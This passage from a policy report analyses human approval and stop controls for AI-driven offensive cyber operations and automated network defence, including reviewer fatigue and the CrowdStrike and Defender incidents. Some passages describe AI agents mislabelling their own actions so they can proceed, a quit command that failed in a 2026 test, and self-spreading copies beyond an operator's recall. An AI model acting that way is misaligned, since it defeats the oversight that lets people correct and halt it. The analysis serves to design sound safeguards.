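One reviewer can handle at most 80 requests an hour, or about 13% of the weapon's actions. Above that, a backlog builds up, most likely when the weapon has reached unfamiliar systems and its requests need the most thought. At that rate, the reviewer has 45 seconds per request, which is enough to confirm that an address is on a list but probably not to establish who owns an unfamiliar server. At five minutes each, 30 requests an hour would occupy two and a half reviewers.

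A serious weakness of the 5% rule is that the reviewer never sees reversible actions against servers that are on the approved list by mistake. Suppose that 1% of the 570 unreviewed actions each hour hit a clinic whose address was wrongly listed. The weapon would then act against the clinic nearly six times an hour, and the reviewer could judge all 30 requests correctly without seeing any of those actions.

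Lists of opponents are often uncertain. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings that the August programme risks blaming the wrong party and causing escalation. The memorandum treats a foreign group as non-governmental unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. When the evidence is unclear, a unit of a foreign state can therefore pass as a criminal gang, and an approver who follows the rule will still approve the wrong kind of target.

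Random checks can miss a wrong target for hours. If the reviewer also sees a random 2% of the routine actions, the extra work takes under nine minutes an hour, but the first action against the clinic that the reviewer sees will, on average, be the fiftieth, almost nine hours into the operation. Checking each target once, just before the weapon first acts on it, is better. At five minutes each, checking 200 addresses takes about 17 hours. The checker should be someone who did not compile the list and should use different evidence, because otherwise the check may repeat the original mistake.

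Somebody must also decide which actions count as irreversible. If the agent labels its own actions, it can mislabel a dangerous action, either by mistake or because the label lets it proceed, and the reviewer would not see it. A fixed rule in separate software is safer. Deleting data, publishing anything and copying the program to a new machine should always require approval, whatever the agent's reasoning.

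### Reviewers who stop checking

Even when the right request reaches a person, that person may approve it without much thought. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to overrate the accuracy of a machine's advice. Margulies cites the example of a doctor who checks a computer's reading of a scan only briefly because the computer is nearly always right. Another is approval fatigue, which comes from having to review too many requests. Tired reviewers may click "approve" even if they don't trust the machine.

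If a reviewer receives 30 requests an hour to approve offensive operations, that makes 240 in an eight-hour shift. If 1% of them are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread is still right about 238 times. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong requests lets one through roughly every four shifts. If tiredness lowers the catch rate to 50%, more than one gets through per shift on average, although the approval rate hardly changes.

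Those rates are invented. There are good reasons to expect that people who supervise offensive AI agents will approve some wrong actions and that their attention will decline, but how often and how quickly is unconfirmed. A planner therefore has no reliable number to put into the calculation. Lavender's 20 seconds measure how long reviewers spent on a decision, not their accuracy, and reviewers see different information for a physical strike than for a cyber operation.

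A unit can measure how often its own reviewers miss wrong requests by planting some among the real ones and blocking those actions even if a reviewer approves them. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of planted requests, the reviewer must catch 59 in a row. At one planted request for every 50 real ones, that takes about 12 shifts. The planted requests must resemble the real mistakes that matter, such as a plausible address with an out-of-date owner, because obvious errors would make the reviewer seem more reliable than they are.

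The simplest protection against fatigue is to send fewer requests, but this makes the approved list more important. A unit that cuts the number of approvals should spend some of the time it saves on checking the list.

### How governments authorise operations

In American law, the power to carry out an offensive cyber operation passes from the president through a chain of delegation. Davis and Biller explain that an agent of the government must always be able to trace its authority through such a chain. In 2018 Congress strengthened the chain by authorising military cyber operations short of open hostilities and classing secret ones as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the approval and reporting rules for covert action. The president or the defence secretary must approve these secret operations, either directly or by approving a plan that includes them.

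These provisions establish who may order an operation, but not which of a program's thousands of actions a person must review. The UK has published similarly general principles. Its National Cyber Force, which brings together intelligence and military staff, said in 2023 that its operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. An operation could count as accountable with one human approval at the start or with hundreds along the way.

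US Army Cyber Command uses AI agents to run, defend and attack networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Its task force began in April with agents for a handful of roles, such as exploitation analyst, and has since grown. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that all of the agents' work still had a human in the loop. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, adds that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may go on to do unsupervised. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reports that Eubank said in August that the command had not let any agent "assume risk on their own behalf".

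It is less clear what "in the loop" means there. Eubank also said that every machine team checks in with the human team daily and that people check its work. At 600 actions an hour, a daily check could come after as many as 14,400 actions, so it would be review after the fact, not approval. The command may well also require approval for riskier steps, but the public statements do not specify which ones. The board's approach of releasing one task at a time is sensible, as long as the board does not treat a good record on analysis as evidence that an agent can choose targets.

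Other parts of the American system are moving towards wider use of AI. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports, citing Politico, that Cyber Command and the NSA set up a task force in the spring to work out how to run commercial models safely on their most secret networks. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told the October conference that fear should not keep the Army from fully embracing the technology. Neither the task force nor Pugh's statement amounts to permission for an AI agent to attack.

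The rules for the August programme were also unfinished when the White House announced it. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the memorandum lacked details that would decide whether it worked. Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026) gives 11 October as the deadline for the operating procedures, but it is unconfirmed whether officials met it. The memorandum does not mention AI, but it directs the coordinating centre to use automation to streamline the programme "wherever appropriate", which could include preparing the packages that the directors approve. If the same software proposes a target and summarises the evidence for it, the written approval becomes a weaker safeguard.

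Congress may go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June. The draft would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or shut them down, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. It would also require the Pentagon to track failures and near misses. These requirements would meet most of an approver's needs. It is unconfirmed whether they would apply to cyber tools, which the existing Directive 3000.09 exempts.

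MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. On 14 July, the Senate had failed to open debate. The House version would set up a system for reporting AI incidents. It is unconfirmed whether the two chambers have since agreed on a text.

### Which operations depend on machine speed

The speed of an opponent's cyberattacks does not mean that American attacks must be equally fast. Commanders object that an opponent will not wait for approvals, and ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks* quotes Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the Air Force's cyber forces, as saying that AI agents now compress months or years of reconnaissance and attack-writing into minutes and seconds. But he concludes that the United States needs defences that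 move as fast.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, distinguishes single actions from whole operations. AI can help a great deal with slow actions, such as finding a flaw or writing an attack, but will hardly speed up network scans or file downloads, which are already fast. Whole operations are slower than the actions within them because people have to weigh legal, political and practical concerns. Lohn expects this to continue as long as people want to stay in control.

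Only some offensive tasks therefore have a deadline that excludes a person.

| Task | What sets the pace | Role for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and preparing tools in a laboratory | The attacker | No approval of each step, since nothing outside is touched |
| Disabling a known server | The attacker, who chooses the time | Approve the target, the method and the final step |
| Staying hidden in a network | The need to avoid detection, which often means moving slowly | Approve each new system |
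| Following an opponent to new servers | The opponent, over minutes or hours | Stay on duty and approve each new owner |
| Interrupting an attack under way | The opponent, sometimes within seconds | Approve a narrow set of actions beforehand |
| Striking back at the apparent source | The time it takes to identify the attacker | Approve after identification |

Machine speed is most dangerous in striking back, although the case for it seems strongest there. An attack often comes through a bystander's machine, so a fast response may hit the bystander. Using a faster weapon does not reveal the attacker's identity any sooner, and the law can rule out a response without that knowledge. Davis and Biller write that countermeasures are unavailable unless it is apparent, in the time available to respond, that a state was responsible and had broken international law.

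The objection does get stronger as AI improves. According to Ceder, Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. Waiting one day for approvals adds less than 1% to a six-month job but 50% to a two-day job, and commanders will then see the approver as the main obstacle. Lohn thinks that fear of an opponent handing decisions to AI may do more to spread the practice than any real advance in capability.

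Governments can speed up human approval without removing it by keeping an approver on duty, preparing the evidence in a standard form and deciding in advance how to handle likely departures from the plan. That should be enough for most planned operations, except when an opponent acts within seconds. In those cases, the pre-approved action should be reversible and confined to systems whose owner is known with certainty.

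### What a stop command can reach

Supervision on the loop assumes that a person can halt the weapon. How much a halt achieves depends on where the software is running.

| What exists when the operator says stop | Effect of the command |
|---|---|
| An agent on the operator's own machines | No new commands go out, but earlier changes remain |
| A copy on another machine, in contact | The copy stops if it receives the command and still obeys it |
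| A copy out of contact | None, unless the copy has a built-in expiry |
| Stolen passwords, published code, or files that others have copied | None |

The 2026 tests produced examples of these limits, even though nobody had designed the agents to spread or to resist removal. AISI's staff could end their runs quickly, but that did not undo what the agents had already done outside the test. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package only after some systems had run it. In the early Opus 4.6 run, the quit command did not work.

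Self-spreading code becomes harder to stop the longer an operator takes to act. If 1,000 copies double in number every ten minutes, and the operator takes half an hour to notice a mistake and decide to stop the code, the stop command has to reach 8,000 copies. If 2% of them are out of contact, 160 keep running. An approver should therefore treat the first time the program copies itself onto another party's machine as irreversible, even if it does nothing harmful there.

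Designers can require each copy of the weapon to receive new permission every hour and to shut down without it, so that losing contact stops the weapon instead of leaving it to run without supervision. The regular messages may help an opponent detect the operation, and an opponent who blocks them can shut the weapon down. Planners who reject the design for these reasons should assume that they will be unable to recall some copies, and ask whether they would still approve the operation.

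Stopping an operation also leaves its damage in place. Margulies would require a state to help repair harm from its countermeasures where feasible, for instance by supplying a software patch, even when the harm is in third countries. To do so, the state has to know which systems it affected and may have to admit the operation to their owners. If it tries to repair the systems secretly, it enters the bystanders' computers a second time, and someone needs to approve that as another engagement.

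## Automatic response and human approval in network defence

The planner of an offensive operation can arrange approvals in advance, but a defender often cannot, because the attacker chooses when to strike. CSET gives the example of HermeticWiper, a destructive program that Russia launched against Ukrainian computers the night before its invasion in February 2022. Engineers analysed it and published ways to recognise it within hours, but it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later.

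Many organisations therefore let security software respond by itself. Unlike the agents in the 2026 tests, this software runs on millions of ordinary machines, and some of its failures are well documented. They mostly involve rules and updates that people wrote, so they are more useful for learning how to release and reverse automatic actions than for understanding how learning agents choose targets.

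### Six steps of response

The table ranks defensive actions roughly by how far they reach and how hard they are to undo.

| Action | Result of a mistake | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | An analyst loses some time | Nothing to undo |
| Block a connection | Some users lose one service | Remove the block |
| Isolate a machine | Everyone who relies on the machine loses it | Reconnect it, if the defender can still reach it |
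| Disable an account | A person or program loses access everywhere the account works | Restore the account, though missed work stays missed |
| Delete or patch | A file disappears or a program stops running | Use a backup or an earlier version, if there is one |
| Act against an outside system | A stranger loses data or service | Often impossible without entering the system again |

The order has exceptions. Isolating the server that looks up addresses for a whole company does more harm than disabling one employee's account, so a defender has to consider which machine is affected as well as the type of action.

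In the first five steps, the software acts only where its owner has control, so if it picks the wrong target, the victim is almost always one of the owner's own users, customers or services. A block also affects the outsider at the other end of the connection, but only in their dealings with this network. The last step can harm people who have no relationship with the defender and may never learn who harmed them. CSET leaves this step out of its vision of autonomous cyber defence, in which agents may make high-impact decisions but act only within the network they defend.

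### When to act without approval

Whether software should act without asking depends on how likely the target is to be hostile and on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, C_false the cost of acting against a harmless one, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real attack alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore better when

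p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose that isolating an employee's laptop by mistake does 1 point of harm and missing an attack on it does 50. The threshold for isolating the laptop is then a 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, chance that it is compromised. For a controller that runs machinery in a plant, a mistaken shutdown might do 200 points of harm and a missed attack 50, which puts the threshold at 200 ÷ 250, or 80%. If a detector gives both machines a 30% chance of being compromised, the software should isolate the laptop immediately and leave the controller running.

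The software can still take a smaller step to protect the controller. If cutting the controller's link to the office network would stop the attack and does only 5 points of harm when it is a mistake, the threshold for that step is 5 ÷ 55, or about 9%. The software should cut the link and ask a person about any further action.

The rule assumes that acting prevents all the damage. If isolation prevents only half of it, C_miss falls to 25 and the laptop's threshold rises to about 4%. The rule also counts the harm from each mistake separately. At a 2% threshold, most of the isolated laptops could be harmless, which is acceptable if the isolations are spread over a month. If the software isolates 500 laptops in an hour, the company stops working and each mistake does far more than 1 point of harm.

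The rule also depends on the probability being well calibrated, which means that about 80% of the cases a detector rates at 80% are hostile. Suppose its developers trained it on examples that were half hostile, but only 1 in 1,000 of the machines it now examines is hostile. A reported 90% means that hostile examples with similar readings outnumbered harmless ones by nine to one in the training data. After correction for the real base rate, the probability is about 0.9%, which is too low to justify isolating even the laptop. The detector would have to report more than 99.97% for the true probability to reach 80%. Software that used the uncorrected 90% would shut down the plant controller, with an expected loss of about 198 points, compared with less than half a point for waiting.

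Developers can check calibration by grouping past cases by reported probability and counting how many in each group were hostile. For rare decisions, such as those about plant controllers, there may be too few cases for this check. If 16 of 20 past cases were hostile, the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so developers would not know whether it was above the threshold. An opponent can also spoil the calibration. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe how an attacker who learns a classifier's weaknesses can flood it with false positives while making dangerous traffic harder to detect.

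### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 an update to Falcon, a security product from the American company CrowdStrike, crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Although that share was small, the social and economic effects were broad because many large organisations used Falcon.

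CrowdStrike's Falcon software installs a program called a sensor on each protected machine. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends the sensors files of criteria for recognising suspicious behaviour, which take effect without any change to the sensor's code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of criteria had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new sets of criteria, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. When the sensors tried to read a 21st value, they read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

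Several checks had missed the mismatch. The validator checked new criteria as if the sensor would supply all 21 values. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the last field, and so did the criteria CrowdStrike had released earlier. Nobody had tested the new criteria in the part of the sensor that would process them. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on a stress test from March, the validator and the earlier successful releases.

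Faulty input data caused the crash by exposing an error in the sensor's code. The sensor did not mistake Windows for an attacker, and CrowdStrike describes the criteria as configuration data, separate from its AI models. Better training data would therefore not have prevented the crash.

The update was available for 78 minutes, which averages roughly 109,000 affected machines per minute. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor itself in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but neither safeguard applied to the files of criteria. Withdrawing the bad file did not repair machines that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows sensors to be back online.

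### Legitimate files removed as malicious

On 13 January 2023, an update to Microsoft Defender caused a rule against malicious Office macros to match harmless files, and Defender deleted them (Woodgate, 2023, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*). Most were shortcuts, the small files that open programs from the Windows menus. Microsoft corrected the rule, but this did not restore the deleted files, so it had to publish separate recovery tools. At first, these could recreate the shortcuts for only some of the affected programs.

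Customers lost nothing if they had set the rule to audit mode, in which the software records what it would have done without doing it. Audit mode lets an organisation count the mistakes a new rule would make before the rule is allowed to delete files, but it does not protect against attacks.

Defender made a similar mistake in 2026 that was easier to reverse. After an update on 30 April, it classed two root certificates from the company DigiCert as malware and quarantined them, which removed them from use without destroying them. Computers use root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust, and Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that the removal disrupted this trust for some organisations. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that a later update restored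 the certificates, and DigiCert's Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, told customers to expect automatic restoration.

Microsoft attributed the 2026 case to an error in its detection logic, but the reason it matched those certificates is unconfirmed. Researchers quoted by iTnews suspected a link to an earlier incident in which attackers obtained 60 other DigiCert certificates and used some of them to sign malware. If they are right, a Defender rule meant to match the stolen certificates matched DigiCert's root certificates.

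### Striking back automatically

In an automatic counterattack, a defensive system identifies the apparent source of an attack and breaks into it, damages it or overloads it without human approval. The main problem with this is that the apparent source is often another victim, because attackers commonly work through third parties' machines, sometimes several in a row. If an intruder uses a clinic's server to attack a bank, the bank's records show the clinic's address, so the bank's counterattack would hit the clinic and leave the intruder's computer untouched.

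A good detector doesn't solve this problem. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability that the incoming traffic is an attack, but only one in five such attacks comes directly from a machine the attacker owns. A counterattack would then have about a 20% chance of hitting the attacker's own machine. If hitting a stranger loses 200 points and letting the attack continue loses 50, that chance would have to be above 80% to justify a counterattack, the same threshold as for the plant controller.

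Feldman and colleagues set out the case for responding actively. Ordinary defence waits for attacks, and a new kind of attack can go unnoticed for a long time. They cite the intruders who spent two years in Yahoo's network and took information on 500 million accounts. They also cite Robert Axelrod's finding that, in repeated games, answering each move in kind, whether hostile or cooperative, was a robust way to get others to cooperate. They add that government procedures for answering physical attacks are too slow for cyberattacks. But they leave open whether counterattack makes sense, and they warn that the pressure to respond faster pushes weapons towards permanent automatic operation.

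The Yahoo case is a weak argument for automatic counterattack, because software cannot strike back at an intruder nobody has noticed. Axelrod's result also applies poorly here, because the players in his games knew who had made the last move. If an intruder works through a clinic's machine and the bank punishes the clinic, he has no reason to stop. This may even encourage him, because he can turn the bank's defences on a victim of his choice by working through its machine. If the clinic also strikes back automatically, the two victims may go on attacking each other after he has left.

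The need for speed is a better argument for automatically breaking into the source of an attack, but a defender can block the connection on its own side just as fast, without knowing who owns the source. Local blocking doesn't help when the incoming traffic is heavy enough to fill the defender's connection. The defender can then ask its network provider to filter the traffic before it reaches that connection, which takes longer but doesn't involve breaking into anything.

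A hijacked machine does harm whoever owns it, and disabling it could protect others. But the owner may depend on it for something more important than stopping the attack, and the defender cannot see what that is. The attacker may also have other hijacked machines ready to replace it. Contacting the owner or the hosting company is slower, but they know what the machine does and can remove the intruder without destroying the machine.

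On balance, these arguments can support a counterattack that a person approves after identifying the attacker, but not an automatic one. The American programme of August 2026 requires written approval for each operation, so it does not allow a company's software to counterattack on its own.

### What an overloaded analyst can add

Alerts normally go to a security operations centre, where analysts decide which to investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. An analyst there who examined 100 random alerts a day would see a real one about every 100 working days.

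They also describe how analysts cope with the load. Some suppress whole categories of alerts, some read only those that the software marks as severe, and some rely too heavily on its severity scores. Attackers can exploit these gaps. If a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day and its ten analysts can each examine 12 an hour for eight hours, they examine 960 and leave more than 90% without a human decision. Adding a request for approval to the same queue may therefore only delay the response.

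Whether approval helps depends on how carefully the analyst checks and how long the attack continues in the meantime. The table compares the expected harm for the laptop and the plant controller, using the same point values as before. The careful analyst stops 90% of wrong actions but also refuses 10% of right ones, and the delay adds 5 points of damage when the attack is real and the analyst approves. The overloaded analyst approves everything without reading it, after a delay that adds 20 points of damage when the attack is real.

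| Case | Act automatically | Do nothing | Careful analyst | Overloaded analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 10% likely to be compromised | 0.9 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Plant controller, 85% likely to be compromised | 30.0 | 42.5 | 11.1 | 47.0 |

Even the careful analyst adds nothing for the laptop, because isolating it by mistake does so little harm. For the controller, the careful analyst cuts the expected harm by almost two-thirds, but the overloaded one raises it above what would be expected from doing nothing. Approval therefore adds protection when a wrong action would do serious harm, the attack is slow enough to allow a check, and the analyst has the time and evidence to refuse. An organisation should keep its few approval requests out of the general queue and send them to someone with no backlog.

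Many intrusions are slow enough for a person to approve the response. *CORTEX* (2025) cites IBM's 2025 figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. A ten-minute wait for approval hardly matters in an intrusion that lasts months, but it could be too long against a program such as HermeticWiper.

When nobody answers a request for approval, the software should follow the threshold rule by default, isolating the laptop but leaving the controller alone until a person decides. An unanswered request counts as a refusal in an offensive operation, but it should not always count as one in defence, because the intruder may already have disabled the analysts' own machines.

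AI can reduce analysts' workload, but the evidence that it does so safely is limited. *CORTEX* describes AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions, closes harmless alerts by itself and passes on critical ones. Such systems reportedly save considerable work while missing few attacks. But if tired analysts used to close a whole category of alerts unread, a system that imitates them will probably learn to do the same. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset had evidence from working security centres. Some of that evidence comes from vendors, including a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot assistant.

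Giving analysts better information might help them more than reducing the number of alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes showing them confidence signals that account for the harm from missed attacks and false alarms. The study relies on simulation and has not yet run its planned test with 25 graduate-level participants and 15 practitioners. It is unconfirmed how much AI assistance reduces wrong automatic actions on working networks.

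### Limits for automatic defences

An organisation can start with a list of protected assets on which software needs a person's approval to go beyond a certain step. The list should include plant controllers, medical devices, main administrator accounts and essential system files. The restriction should apply only to automatic action. The software should still monitor these systems closely, because an intruder who learns what is on the list has a reason to hide there. CSET likewise recommends matching an agent's authority to the risk of its decisions.

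The software should also take the least drastic step that would stop the attack, and prefer steps it can undo. For example, it can quarantine a file before deleting it, or block one connection before isolating the machine.

Reversible actions need time limits. If a mistaken isolation does 1 point of harm an hour and nobody reviews it over a 60-hour weekend, C_false is 60 and the laptop's threshold rises from 2% to 55%. A one-hour limit brings it back to 2%. But an intruder could wait for the hour to pass, so the software should check for fresh evidence before it reconnects the machine and call a person if it finds any.

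Another limit should cap the number of actions across the whole network. Kott and colleagues imagine a set of network gateways that have each learned to slow down when traffic from a single source suddenly rises. In an emergency they would all slow down together, just when people most needed the network, even though each gateway would work correctly when tested alone. The NATO report suggests giving the gateways different logic, as people have. A cap is simpler. For example, a company with 10,000 machines might let the software isolate 50 an hour and require a person to authorise more. The cap would also limit how many machines an attacker could get isolated by flooding the detector with false positives. However, the response to a fast-spreading worm could reach the limit within minutes, so someone must be available to raise it.

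Staged release limits the harm from a bad rule or update. The defender first sends each new rule or update to a small group of machines, often called a canary group, watches for crashes and false alarms, and then sends it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had started by sending its faulty update to 1% of the machines that failed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for its detection criteria and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

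A canary group has to be large and varied enough to reveal rarer faults. As with clean test runs, it takes about 3,000 machines to be 95% sure of seeing a fault that affects one in 1,000. A group of only office computers will reveal nothing about medical devices. Each stage delays protection for the remaining machines, which matters when an attack is already spreading. But CrowdStrike's July update was meant to collect information on possible new techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done little harm.

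Finally, defenders have to rehearse reversing an automatic response, including when the network no longer works. In April 2010 an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to identify a necessary Windows file as a virus, according to US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010). Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, reports that affected machines restarted repeatedly and lost their network connection. The central tool that had distributed the update could therefore not reach them to undo it. One reader commented that almost all of an organisation's 600 users had lost the use of their computers and that staff had to visit each machine. Another wrote that their organisation had benefited from always trying updates on an evaluation group first.

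A useful recovery rehearsal starts with test machines that will not boot or connect, which staff must restore using tools and passwords stored elsewhere. They should multiply the time per machine by the number of machines a bad update could reach. At 15 minutes each, 600 machines would take ten people 15 hours.
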